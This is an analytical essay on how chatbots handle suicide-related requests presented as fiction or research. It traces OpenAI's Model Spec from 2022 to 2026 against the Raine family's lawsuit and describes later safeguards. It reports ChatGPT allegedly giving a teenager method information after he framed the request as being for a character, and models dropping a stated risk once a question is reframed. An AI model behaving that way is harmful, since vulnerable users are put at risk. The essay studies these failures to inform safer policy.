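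Instructions could contribute to a death, and withholding them usually just makes a writer's paragraph vaguer, so withholding them could easily be right even if the chance that the user is at risk is only 1%. Withholding them would also protect the 40 at-risk users in the table who disclosed nothing. A scene that shows a character's despair without instructions has a smaller expected harm, and a writer loses more if the assistant refuses to write it. If the harm were ten times the writer's loss, the assistant should write the scene at 1% and decline at 38%. A risk signal therefore matters most for requests that would normally be acceptable.

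### Does a story need operational detail?

Without giving operational detail, a novel can show that a character died by suicide, what led up to it and how her sister found out. No reader needs to use the text as instructions, so it doesn't matter whether an invented procedure would work.

Professional advice for screenwriters is stricter still. Mindframe's *Quick reference guide for depicting suicide on stage and screen*, from an Australian programme on the safe portrayal of suicide, tells them to remove every depiction of method and location, including props and sounds from which an audience could infer them. It says a story can still be powerful without these details. If a production can leave out the method, most stories can do without instructions for it, though a novelist may disagree, and a film reaches far more people than a chat does.

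Some fiction writers do have a real interest in accuracy. The solution to a detective story may depend on whether a death was physically possible in the way a witness claims, and a realist writer may worry that a doctor will notice a mistake. A chatbot that withholds accurate details will make some books slightly worse. These writers can consult a doctor, a retired investigator or an editor, who can ask about the plot and notice if something seems wrong. Mindframe also reviews scripts and drafts for free, though its help is meant for people working in stage and screen.

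An assistant can easily move from depiction to operational detail by accident. If a writer describes a method and asks only whether it is realistic, an assistant that answers "yes" or corrects one detail has confirmed or improved a set of instructions without writing any. ChatGPT's offer to help Adam Raine with accuracy and realism carried this risk.

A farewell letter in a story contains no technical information, but the user could take it out and use it unchanged, as they could with the restaurant review. Instead of writing the whole letter, the assistant could show the character struggling to write it and quote a line or two.

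A useful test is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier" to a harmful act, which Yuan and colleagues give as the standard in OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing. For fiction, the assistant would ask what a reader could do after reading the passage that they couldn't do before. The answer is the same whether a character or a narrator supplies the information.

A depiction of suicide can also do harm without including instructions. Mindframe advises against presenting suicide as a logical choice or an inevitable outcome, and against attributing it to a single cause. A scene in which death solves a character's problems could harm someone who feels trapped in the same way, even if it contains no operational detail. So when a user has shown signs of risk, removing the instructions from a scene isn't enough.

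### Three rules and five users

A developer could choose among three simple rules. The assistant could accept the purpose and give whatever the user says the story or study needs. It could ignore the purpose and respond as if the user were asking for personal reasons. Or it could allow depiction and general discussion for that purpose, but never operational detail, and end that permission when a risk signal appears. The table shows how the assistant would respond to five users under each rule.

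| User | Accept the purpose | Ignore the purpose | Depiction only, lapsing after a risk signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist with no risk signal | Scene with usable detail | Crisis line, no scene | Scene without usable detail |
| Bereaved memoirist | Any detail requested about the death | Crisis line, no help with the chapter | Help with the chapter, and a question if the writer's own safety is unclear |
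| Teenager with a school assignment | Anything the assignment is said to require | No help with the assignment | Themes, causes, statistics and warning signs |
| Prevention researcher | Anything described as research | Refusal to analyse the data | Analysis, unless the system mistakes the data for a disclosure |
| User whose character resembles him | Scene with usable detail | Crisis line, no talk about the character | A question about him before the scene |

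The novelist is the easiest case. Ignoring her purpose blocks a legitimate book, but accepting it gives her more information than most stories need and gives the same information to the 40 silent at-risk users in the example. Under the third rule, she gets her scene and loses only technical accuracy that few readers would notice. OpenAI's chief executive described something close to this for adults in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025).

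The memoirist's case is harder because his story is true and he may already know how his brother died. He needs help deciding how much to tell and how to write about the months afterwards, not an explanation of the death. He might also write that he didn't want to go on living after the funeral. A keyword filter would treat that as a current disclosure, though it could describe a feeling from ten years ago. The assistant still shouldn't dismiss it, since Mindframe warns that exposure to method or location is a particular risk for people already affected by suicide.

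The sensible response is to ask him how he is now. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. A chatbot is not a clinician, so the benefit may not carry over fully. Still, the question is only a small burden on the memoirist, and his answer may show whether he is describing the past or the present. A bare "no" wouldn't show much, for the reasons in the example, but an account of what has changed since the funeral would.

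The teenager's assignment might be an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Accepting the purpose is risky because a teenager can easily say "it's for school", and no school assignment requires instructions for suicide. Ignoring it would leave a student unable to discuss a play on the syllabus. Under the third rule, the chatbot gives her what the essay needs and asks more readily how she is. OpenAI's stricter rule for teenagers, which bars discussion of suicide even in creative writing, could also block help with the essay if the company applied it literally.

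Prevention researchers often don't need operational detail from a chatbot. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used GPT-4o mini to classify whether short pieces of text typed by adolescents contained suicidal language. The model only had to return a yes or no for each one.

The lapse rule could fail badly here, because the researchers' data consists largely of other people's risk signals. A system that cannot distinguish quoted text from a user's own words might cut off the project at the first entry. But researchers are also the group whose purpose is easiest to check outside the conversation. The keyboard team used an institutional version of the model, and a developer could grant such accounts wider permissions after checking the institution and the project.

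The last user's character is a 19-year-old who has just left college and lives above a laundrette, as is the user himself. Many first novels are autobiographical, so the resemblance proves little. In another invented calculation, suppose half of the 100 at-risk users and 10% of the 9,900 others write characters who closely resemble themselves. The resemblance would raise the chance that a user is at risk from 1% to about 5%, or 50 out of 1,040. That is enough reason to ask how he is doing, but not to treat the character's thoughts as a confession. If he says he wrote the character because he feels the same way and can't see a way out, the permission to depict suicide should end.

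A lapse rule only helps if the system retains the signal. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which many models disregarded an explicit statement of risk once the user framed later questions differently. But Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude held firm after a sign of crisis even when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

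The lapse also needs a defined end. It would have no effect if it ended as soon as the user mentioned the story again, but a lapse of years would punish people for having been honest and give them a reason to hide their feelings next time. A moderate choice would be to continue it for the rest of the conversation and for some period afterwards, whatever reasons the user then gives. A writer who is wrongly affected would lose help with some scenes for a while, but wouldn't lose operational detail, because the rule never allowed it.

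### When fiction is the only way to talk

Some people can express a wish to die only through a character. An assistant that refuses the story may silence them, which is the most serious objection to ignoring a stated purpose or letting it lapse. Sewell Setzer wrote about his despair as "Daenero", and he might not have written about it at all if the app had allowed only literal statements.

Studies of refusals support part of the objection. Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including both people who used chatbots for mental health support and mental health professionals. Users described shame, anger and a feeling of losing a friend when the chatbot refused. One professional thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But in the survey, users rated refusals as only slightly harmful, and professionals rated them as slightly helpful.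 One user later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help.

The tone of a refusal can add to the harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models refuse requests about suicide and self-harm more caringly than other harmful requests, yet about 40% of those refusals still express a negative judgement. Someone who has just risked speaking through a character may take that judgement as disapproval of his feelings.

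But the objection only justifies talking about the character's feelings, not giving instructions, because people can say they are in despair without a working method. The depiction-only rule already allows that conversation before any risk signal. The difficulty begins after a risk signal, when the assistant should stop writing the suicide scene but must keep talking with the user.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) treats a refusal as a "supportive act" rather than the end of an exchange. For the young man above the laundrette, the assistant could decline to write the death, say plainly that it is worried about him, and ask whether he is safe tonight. It could also keep talking about what the character is going through and whom he might tell. If he prefers to answer as the character, the assistant can listen, but express its concern and give the crisis line outside the story so that he doesn't mistake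 them for dialogue.

Training a model only to refuse less would not produce this. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the others almost never refused. Even when the models engaged, many of the replies were poor, mainly because they paid too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

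The researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing in two of the models. Both engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. Written guidance from clinicians worked better, reducing both refusals and risky replies. It covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person find support, with different instructions for three levels of concern. Another AI model graded the replies, and the posts were not framed as fiction, so this is only indirect evidence about how models respond to someone speaking through a character.

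Yuan and colleagues describe a policy in which the model politely refuses and disengages when someone clearly states an intent to cause harm, such as blowing up a building. That makes sense for a would-be bomber, but it would be wrong for a suicidal user, who needs the assistant to stay in the conversation when he finally says what he means.

The objection is still partly right. Even a kindly asked direct question takes away the protection the story gave the user. He may close the app, or learn to write characters who resemble him less. One user told Tang and colleagues that an unexpected refusal made the chatbot seem no longer on his side and left him worrying about what would happen to his information. Asking will end some of these conversations, but an assistant that never asks will keep them going without finding out whether the user is safe, as the character Dany did with Sewell.

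## OpenAI's written rules on fiction and self-harm, 2022 to 2026

When ChatGPT answered Adam Raine "for a character" in March 2025, OpenAI's rules already barred it from enabling self-harm, with no exception for fiction. If his parents describe the answer accurately, it broke those rules even if he was writing a story. His parents still blame the rules, because they say OpenAI removed safeguards from them in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The written rules support part of the claim about May 2024 but little of the claim about February 2025.

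### The texts of 2022, 2024 and 2025

The oldest text, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, contains guidelines that OpenAI used in fine-tuning, the stage of training that shapes how a model answers. According to Fortune (2023), they are dated July 2022 and were updated in December. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* reproduces one page, which lists kinds of "inappropriate content" that ChatGPT should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that", including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

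A story in which a character dies by suicide "depicts" suicide, so a literal reading of OpenAI's list barred ChatGPT from writing one. OpenAI defined violence more narrowly on the same list, as content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, so the same reading allowed ChatGPT to write a story in which a character is murdered.

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024. It divided the document into rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. One rule was that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". By default, ChatGPT was also supposed to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources.

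OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 12 February replaced rules and defaults with ranked levels of authority. Users and outside developers cannot override anything at the highest level, "Platform". OpenAI put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at that level, in the same words as before, and a longer passage on mental health conversations at the lower "User" level.

| Version | Self-harm | Creative work | Purpose and intent |
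|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | No exception for stories | No exception for research or education |
| 8 May 2024 | Do not encourage or enable it; do not "change or quit" a mental health conversation | Help if the content would suit a workplace; nothing specific on suicide in fiction | Assume best intentions, as a default |
| 12 February 2025 | Same ban, at the highest level; "never" change or quit the conversation | A creative context can justify gore or erotica; nothing specific on suicide in fiction | Assume best intentions if a request is ambiguous, now at the highest level |

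### The first alleged removal

The parents say that until May 2024 ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion" of suicide. The 2022 text is narrower because it applies only when a user requests certain content, so it does not cover a teenager who writes that he feels numb. It also does not mention ending the conversation.

After OpenAI dropped the word "depicts", stories about suicide no longer fell under a written ban. The company also came to treat a flat refusal to someone in distress as a mistake. In one example in the February 2025 version, a user says he might kill himself, and OpenAI marks a reply that changes the subject as a violation. The parents want something close to what a safety employee described to The New York Times, replies that only refer the user to a crisis line.

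The family's lawyers are less accurate about what replaced the old rule. In *News Alert*, they call staying engaged "the primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one. OpenAI ranked the ban higher, because it was a rule and staying in the conversation was only a default. The complaint quotes the default at length but stops just before the sentence in which OpenAI refers back to the ban, although the parents mention the ban elsewhere.

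They also call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", but a chatbot can refuse to give information and still keep talking. In OpenAI's February 2025 example, the assistant declines to answer a question about methods, gives a crisis line and offers to listen.

The parents' argument is stronger on what happens in practice. An assistant that keeps talking to the same person for months has many chances to get the refusal wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a model's safety training may "degrade" in long exchanges. Ending the conversation would have avoided that danger, but it would also have left the user alone.

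### The second alleged removal

According to the parents, in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and merely told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations". OpenAI did move its self-harm ban, but the May 2024 version of its Model Spec has no list called "disallowed content". The ban seems to have been part of that version's rule on information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do serious harm, because *Introducing the Model Spec* names six rules and none of them is about self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI put information hazards on a new list of disallowed content and gave self-harm a separate heading under "Take extra care in risky situations".

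The self-harm ban kept its rank. OpenAI put it at the same level as its rules on copyright and weapons. The complaint reproduces the "extra care" heading with only the first passage under it, which is about preventing "imminent real-world harm". OpenAI illustrates that passage with a gas leak, unsteady scaffolding and a first-time chainsaw user. The self-harm ban comes further down and applies whether or not the harm is imminent.

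The lawyers' press notice is therefore wrong to claim that ChatGPT "could help" with suicide as long as death was not happening at that moment. They are more careful in the amended complaint, where they acknowledge that the ban was still in the text and argue that OpenAI knew it did not work.

Instructions for suicide may even have stayed on the disallowed list. OpenAI's February definition of information hazards includes "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that "could harm people". Suicide fits that wording, although OpenAI's examples concern weapons and drugs. If so, a research purpose would not have helped the user either, because OpenAI allowed no "good cause" exception for this category, even for research that seemed legitimate.

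The parents could have made a better argument from the same passage. OpenAI wrote that a user's stated purpose does not justify providing information hazards, but it did not repeat this next to the self-harm ban. Someone preparing training examples from the self-harm passage alone would find no guidance on how to handle a user who says the question is for a novel.

One February change, which the parents do not mention, made the rules stricter. In May 2024, OpenAI had told ChatGPT never to refuse to transform or analyse text the user supplied, "notwithstanding the rules stated above", which included the self-harm ban. In February, the company limited this exception to certain kinds of content, not including self-harm, and said that ChatGPT must not refine dangerous details. A novelist could still get help with a scene she pasted in, but supplying the text no longer overrode the ban.

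OpenAI denies the parents' allegations, as Dataconomy's *New ChatGPT rules target self harm and sexual role play* (2025) notes, but press accounts of its court answer focus on causation and misuse, not on the history of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the family sued, gives the company's general position that it trains ChatGPT "to not comply" when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, and to steer that person towards help. This matches the written ban but doesn't address the parents' argument that dropping the 2022 refusal made ChatGPT less safe.

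### What the rules said about a user's reasons

In the February revision, OpenAI raised "assume best intentions" from a default to the highest level, which could help a user who gives a pretext. The parents say this instruction "overrode every safety protocol" on Adam's last night.

On paper it could not have done so, because OpenAI limited it to ambiguous requests and made it subject to the specific bans, including the one on self-harm. If two instructions at the highest level conflicted, ChatGPT was to do nothing. OpenAI also told ChatGPT to consider the user's history where available, which would have made Adam's requests less ambiguous if the model received his earlier messages.

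OpenAI accepted that a different framing would sometimes change the answer. In its example, ChatGPT should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. The company called this an issue of "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which is close to its later defence in *Raine*. But the passage also helps the parents, because it shows that OpenAI expected false framings before Adam used one.

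In OpenAI's own example, the shopkeeper has a good reason for asking, but the recommended answer still lists methods only in general terms, "without detailed instructions for how to carry them out". OpenAI told ChatGPT that if a user with an acceptable goal asks for prohibited help, it should decline that help and suggest another way to reach the goal. In the March exchange, this would have meant helping with the character and leaving out the materials and steps.

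Another instruction barred ChatGPT from asking users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse. The parents argue that this left it unable to find out whether a request was really about suicide. They blame the rush to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, but the instruction appears in the February 2025 version, in a section on illicit behaviour. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. ChatGPT should calculate it if the user gives no purpose and refuse if he says he means to build the bomb, but it should not ask him his purpose.

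Such a rule makes sense because asking can show a user which answer will get him the information, as ChatGPT's mention of writing may have done with Adam. The rule still allows asking a user whether he is safe, if the question is meant to help him and his answer does not get him the information.

The February text covers role-play only briefly. OpenAI told ChatGPT to go along with role-play and creative projects without correcting the opinions in them, but not to let a persona change how it interprets its highest-ranking rules. ChatGPT could therefore voice a character who had lost hope, but not give instructions for self-harm in that character's voice.

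### Whether the model changed with the text

A change in a published document does not show that ChatGPT changed. OpenAI wrote on 8 May 2024 that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from documents it had already used in training. It launched GPT-4o five days later, so it is very unlikely to have trained the model on the finished text. The older training documents might already have included the instruction to keep talking. If so, the parents would have the date wrong, but their complaint about the instruction could still be right.

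The February revision has the same problem. OpenAI wrote at the time that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A sentence added on 12 February may have affected ChatGPT's responses weeks later or not at all, and ChatGPT may already have behaved that way.

The parents rely partly on the timing of Adam's daily use, which they say grew from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. They connect this rise with the new rules, but his worsening condition could explain it. By their own account, ChatGPT had also been giving him detailed information about methods since January, before the revision.

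The plaintiffs also allege a wider effect, saying that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. They make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they cannot yet support from direct knowledge. If the data exists, it should emerge when the two sides exchange evidence. Even then, some of the rise could be due to the rapid growth in ChatGPT's users.

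They also argue that ChatGPT's replies resemble the February guidance, which they reduce to three steps: acknowledge the emotion, reassure the user and continue the conversation. They find all three in the reply in which ChatGPT offered to help Adam write to his parents. The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI also told ChatGPT not to normalise harmful behaviour, and this reply normalised it. A model that had learned only the instructions to comfort users might write this way, but so might one that had learned to agree with them.

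The parents' argument about the two revisions does not compare ChatGPT's responses before and after them. A better test would ask the same questions of the versions of ChatGPT in use before and after each revision, with and without a claim to be writing a story. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses the general problem of measuring whether models follow their developers' published rules.

### One rule for adults and another for teenagers

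OpenAI's clearest statement about fiction came from its chief executive, Sam Altman, outside the Model Spec. On 16 September 2025, he wrote that ChatGPT "by default" should not give instructions for suicide, but that it should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. He presented this as part of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, "even in a creative writing setting", and would apply the same rule when it could not tell a user's age.

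Altman did not say how much detail the adult's story may contain. He might have meant that ChatGPT should write the scene but leave out details someone could use for self-harm, or that a story is an exception to the ban on instructions. heise online's *Sam Altman talks about ChatGPT for young people in a blog post* took the first view, reporting that adults would get help with the story but not instructions. That is the more natural reading, and the only one that fits the Model Spec.

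The words "by default" cause some doubt, because OpenAI uses "default" to mean something users can override. The self-harm ban had never been a default in the Model Spec. Altman was writing for the general public and probably used the phrase loosely, but a company that wants to rule out an exception for fiction should leave the phrase out.

Altman also did not explain what happens when an adult has already shown signs of risk. His plan to contact parents, or the authorities if harm is imminent, covers only users under 18. Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti were all adults. If any of them had asked for help with a story after describing suicidal thoughts, Altman's rule, taken alone, would have required ChatGPT to help.

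OpenAI addresses part of this gap in a separate post on sensitive conversations, where it writes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. The company says it has updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT can take those signs into account and refuse, de-escalate and guide the user towards support. A request for a story about suicide could be one such request. OpenAI would still need to decide how long an earlier sign should count and how a novelist could show that she is safe.

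The rule for teenagers has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it forbids ChatGPT to discuss suicide with a suicidal teenager, while the Model Spec of the time barred it from ever quitting such a conversation. Altman can't have meant complete silence, since OpenAI would have to notice a teenager was in danger before contacting the parents. He may have meant ChatGPT should respond to the danger without discussing suicide as a subject.

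This rule was also the closest OpenAI had come to what Adam's parents wanted. Five weeks later, they wrote in the amended complaint that the company had refused to restore a "bright-line rule" against engaging with users about self-harm. That was true for adults, but OpenAI had at least announced such a rule for teenagers. The parents could fairly reply that the rule would not protect anyone until the model followed it.

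### The revisions of October and December 2025

The Model Spec changed more slowly. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 11 April, the day Adam died, kept the February wording of the general principles. His parents' lawyers wrote in October that the guidelines in place when he died had not changed.

Five days after the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint, OpenAI issued a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October. It renames the highest level of rules "Root" and adds a "System" level below it. OpenAI can vary System rules by a user's age, and neither users nor outside developers can override them. A teenager therefore could not cancel such a rule by saying that a request was for a story.

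OpenAI also changed its general description of harmful requests, which gives self-harm instructions as an example. In February it wrote that certain categories require "refusal or extra caution", and in October it changed this to "refusal or safe completion". "Safe completion" refers to the partial answers that Yuan and colleagues describe, and it specifies the reply OpenAI wants more precisely than "extra caution" did.

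On 18 December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, promising "to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals", as quoted by Dataconomy. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes existing safeguards for teenagers, which guide ChatGPT to take "extra care" when discussing self-harm and suicide, sexual role-play, dangerous activities and some other subjects. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

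Altman had promised in September that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, and "extra care when discussing" it is a weaker commitment. The wording also resembles the February heading that the Raines had attacked. OpenAI may have decided that a complete ban would fail teenagers who want to talk about their own feelings or have to write about *Romeo and Juliet*. It may also have kept the ban on discussing suicide in creative writing but not repeated it in the announcement.

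Press accounts disagree about which safeguards still apply when a teenager frames a request as fictional or educational. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* mentions such framings only for romantic and sexual role-play, which ChatGPT must refuse even if the teenager calls it fictional, historical or educational. SQ Magazine reports that the safeguards in general, including those on self-harm, still apply to requests framed as fictional or educational. The difference hardly matters for self-harm instructions, because the general ban on them never had an exception for fiction. It matters more for a 16-year-old who wants to write a sad story that contains no instructions.

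The rules in the table come from OpenAI's statements up to December 2025. The company revises the Model Spec often, so the wording in force in late 2026 may differ.

| What the user wants | Adult | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for suicide | Refuse; no written exception for fiction | Refuse; no written exception for fiction |
| A story that depicts suicide | Help, with the permitted detail unstated | Refuse under Altman's September rule; the December announcement mentions only extra care |
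| To talk about their own suicidal thoughts | Keep talking, encourage support and give crisis resources | Extra care, with encouragement to seek help offline |
| A story, after signs of risk | Take the earlier signs into account, possibly refusing | No separate rule announced for stories |

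## Changes to the products after the lawsuits

Since August 2025, OpenAI has begun training ChatGPT to limit what its replies contain, carrying warnings from one chat to the next, and estimating users' ages. Character.AI stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters. Some of these changes make giving a false purpose less useful. Others keep the exception for fiction but restrict who can use it.

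### Limiting the reply instead of judging the user

Safe completions, the training method behind GPT-5's partial answers, came too early to be a response to the Raine suit. Yuan and colleagues dated their paper 11 August 2025, and the family sued on 26 August. Adam had used GPT-4o, an older model from when OpenAI trained ChatGPT either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. A convincing purpose could do a lot of harm under that approach, because once the model had classed a request as harmless, its training did little to limit the detail in its answer.

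Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, researchers give a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before replying) a risky request and OpenAI's policy on that subject, which the model consults as it answers. Another model removes unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy's requirements from these examples. It learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general information where the policy restricts the details, and to refuse with a short reason and some alternatives if no part of an answer would be safe. The second stage trains the model with the reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score.

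In principle, a stated purpose should then affect only the helpfulness score. If a user says she is writing a novel, a scene becomes the most helpful reply, but the limit on usable instructions does not change.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a technical question about setting off fireworks, which could come from a display organiser, a student or someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Part of this advice began "If you're working on a permitted, professional display". ChatGPT had also mentioned an acceptable purpose to Adam Raine, but a user who told GPT-5 that he was organising a display should still get only the same advice about standards and suppliers.

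A genuine organiser loses some help, since o3 would have done the calculation. The method can also fail because the models that score a reply also read the user's request. If the request is full of convincing detail about a novel, a scoring model may rate the same instructions as less dangerous, and the model in training would learn that mistake. The researchers know that people disguise harmful requests as coursework or security research and then press for specific details. Their reward penalises such details according to the risk, but a model still has to recognise those details.

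OpenAI's mental health post of 26 August lists safe completions among GPT-5's improvements, although the original tests of that method left out self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes building on the method for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Remembering what the user said before

A scene that is fine for most novelists may be dangerous for someone who described suicidal thoughts an hour earlier. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that safety training can weaken in long exchanges. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

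OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, which automatically block replies that go against the model's training, had missed some, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. That should help when a fictional framing lowers a score to slightly below the threshold. It could not help with a score like the 0% that Adam's parents report for his final photograph, because a threshold low enough to flag that photograph would flag every other image too.

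In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The user has not mentioned a story, but OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might "infer play" and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The company planned to update GPT-5 so that it would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and tell him to rest. Jonathan Gavalas's father describes a much worse version of the same failure in Google's Gemini.

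A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By October, OpenAI described this real-time router as already in use. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports moving such conversations to safer models, so someone chatting with one model may get a reply from another when the subject turns to suicide. When a user gives a false purpose, the router only helps if it classifies the conversation as sensitive. If it classifies a question about a character as ordinary creative writing, the original model will answer.

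In February 2026 OpenAI reported new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. On 14 May it described a system in which a separate model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about an earlier sign of danger. If the concern is serious, ChatGPT can use the note in a later chat, and may then withhold details or suggest something safer. This addresses a possible gap in *Raine*, where it is unclear whether the model still had Adam's earlier messages about suicide when he said he was building a character.

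OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise ordinary chats. Mental health professionals advised the company on when to create a note and how long to take it into account. This approach is similar to the depiction-only rule that lapses after a risk signal. OpenAI doesn't say how long a note lasts or whether users can see or correct it.

Correction matters to writers because, if a novelist pastes in a chapter narrated by a suicidal man, a model could record his despair as hers and carry the note into her next chat. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so such mistakes are possible. The company also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, but this is only slightly reassuring for someone writing a novel about suicide, which rarely comes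 up in everyday chats.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that has let adults nominate a friend, relative or carer since 7 May. The company may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs that the user could be in danger. A reviewer who sees the messages around a story is probably harder to mislead than a classifier that scores one line. But users have to sign up beforehand, and people who hide suicidal thoughts behind a character may be among the least likely to do so.

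### Offering help alongside a story

Anthropic handles fiction differently on Claude.ai, its consumer app. Its classifier flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Either one brings up a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Under Anthropic's written protocol, people who ask how to help someone else in distress also see the banner.

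This banner should appear even when a user calls the request fiction, because a story about suicide is itself a reason to show it. In the restaurant-review example, calling the request fiction could keep the notice from appearing. The system doesn't have to determine whether the user or the character is in despair. The banner is also only a minor inconvenience to an honest writer, since it does not block Claude's reply.

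For the same reason, the banner doesn't limit how much detail the reply contains, which depends on Claude's training. Someone who writes about suicide every day, whether she is a novelist or in danger herself, may also stop noticing the banner.

California law may have influenced the protocol. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol against producing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details. Anthropic addresses the same topics but does not name the law, and a general assistant may not meet the definition of a companion chatbot. The banner for fiction appears to go further than the statute requires.

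### Age and access to stories

Sam Altman's September 2025 rule allows adults, but not teenagers, to get help with a story that depicts suicide. The rule works only if OpenAI can identify teenagers, and users can lie about their age as easily as about why they want the help.

OpenAI has chosen to estimate users' ages. HWSW's *Letiltja a Meta a tiniket az AI karakterekről*, a Hungarian technology report, dates the announcement of age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans to January 2026, after tests began in some countries in December. The feature was due to reach the European Union within weeks.

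On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to this version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17. On that wording, a 15-year-old can't leave the teen version just by claiming to be 30. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026) reports that the estimate uses factors such as the types of questions a user asks, and that OpenAI does not verify ages. It also reports that the teen version restricts content about suicide and self-harm.

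This gives OpenAI more evidence than it has for a stated purpose, where it often has only the user's word. It will still misjudge some users' ages. A 40-year-old who writes novels for teenagers and asks about exams and school dances all week could lose help with a chapter. A 17-year-old who mostly asks about tax forms could get the adult rule. Treating users of uncertain age as teenagers, as Altman promised, protects more minors but will refuse help to more adult writers.

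The teenage rule would have covered only two of the five people whose deaths led to the main OpenAI suits, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, and only if the system had estimated their ages correctly.

Parental controls have less effect on which users the chatbot will write a story for. They let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours of use and turn off some features, and a linked account should give OpenAI better evidence of the user's age than an estimate. By February 2026, the controls also sent parents safety notifications. But both parent and child have to opt in, and a parent who thinks the chatbot is only for schoolwork, as Cedric Lacey did, may never suggest linking accounts.

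Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the teen version should be safe even without parental controls. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the launch a step forward but warned parents about a "false sense of safety". OpenAI designed this version to avoid romantic chats and any suggestion that it has feelings for the user. This design could make an attachment like Sewell's to Dany less likely, but it wouldn't stop a teenager from giving a false purpose for a request.

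### Ending open-ended role-play for minors

Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that Character.AI had decided to end "open-ended" chats with characters for users under 18 by 25 November, a much broader change than restricting certain subjects. Until that date, the company would limit these chats to two hours a day at first and later to less. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* dates the start of the phase-out to 24 November in the United States, with other countries to follow.

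Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with characters. In Stories, the replacement TechRadar describes, users make choices about the characters and plot of a visual narrative. This is still fiction, but choosing what happens in a plot gives a child much less room to confide than a blank message box does. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta could hardly have used that format to spend months telling a character how they felt.

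SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which cites press reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a significant concession because it implies that better filters might not have been enough. Juliana's case suggests the same, since Hero's reported pep talks would probably have passed any filter.

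About two million of the app's 20 million users were minors who would lose their chats. Some were probably as attached to a character as Sewell was, which is a good reason for cutting the hours gradually. A teenager who could talk about despair only through a character lost that outlet, and might look for another chatbot with weaker protections.

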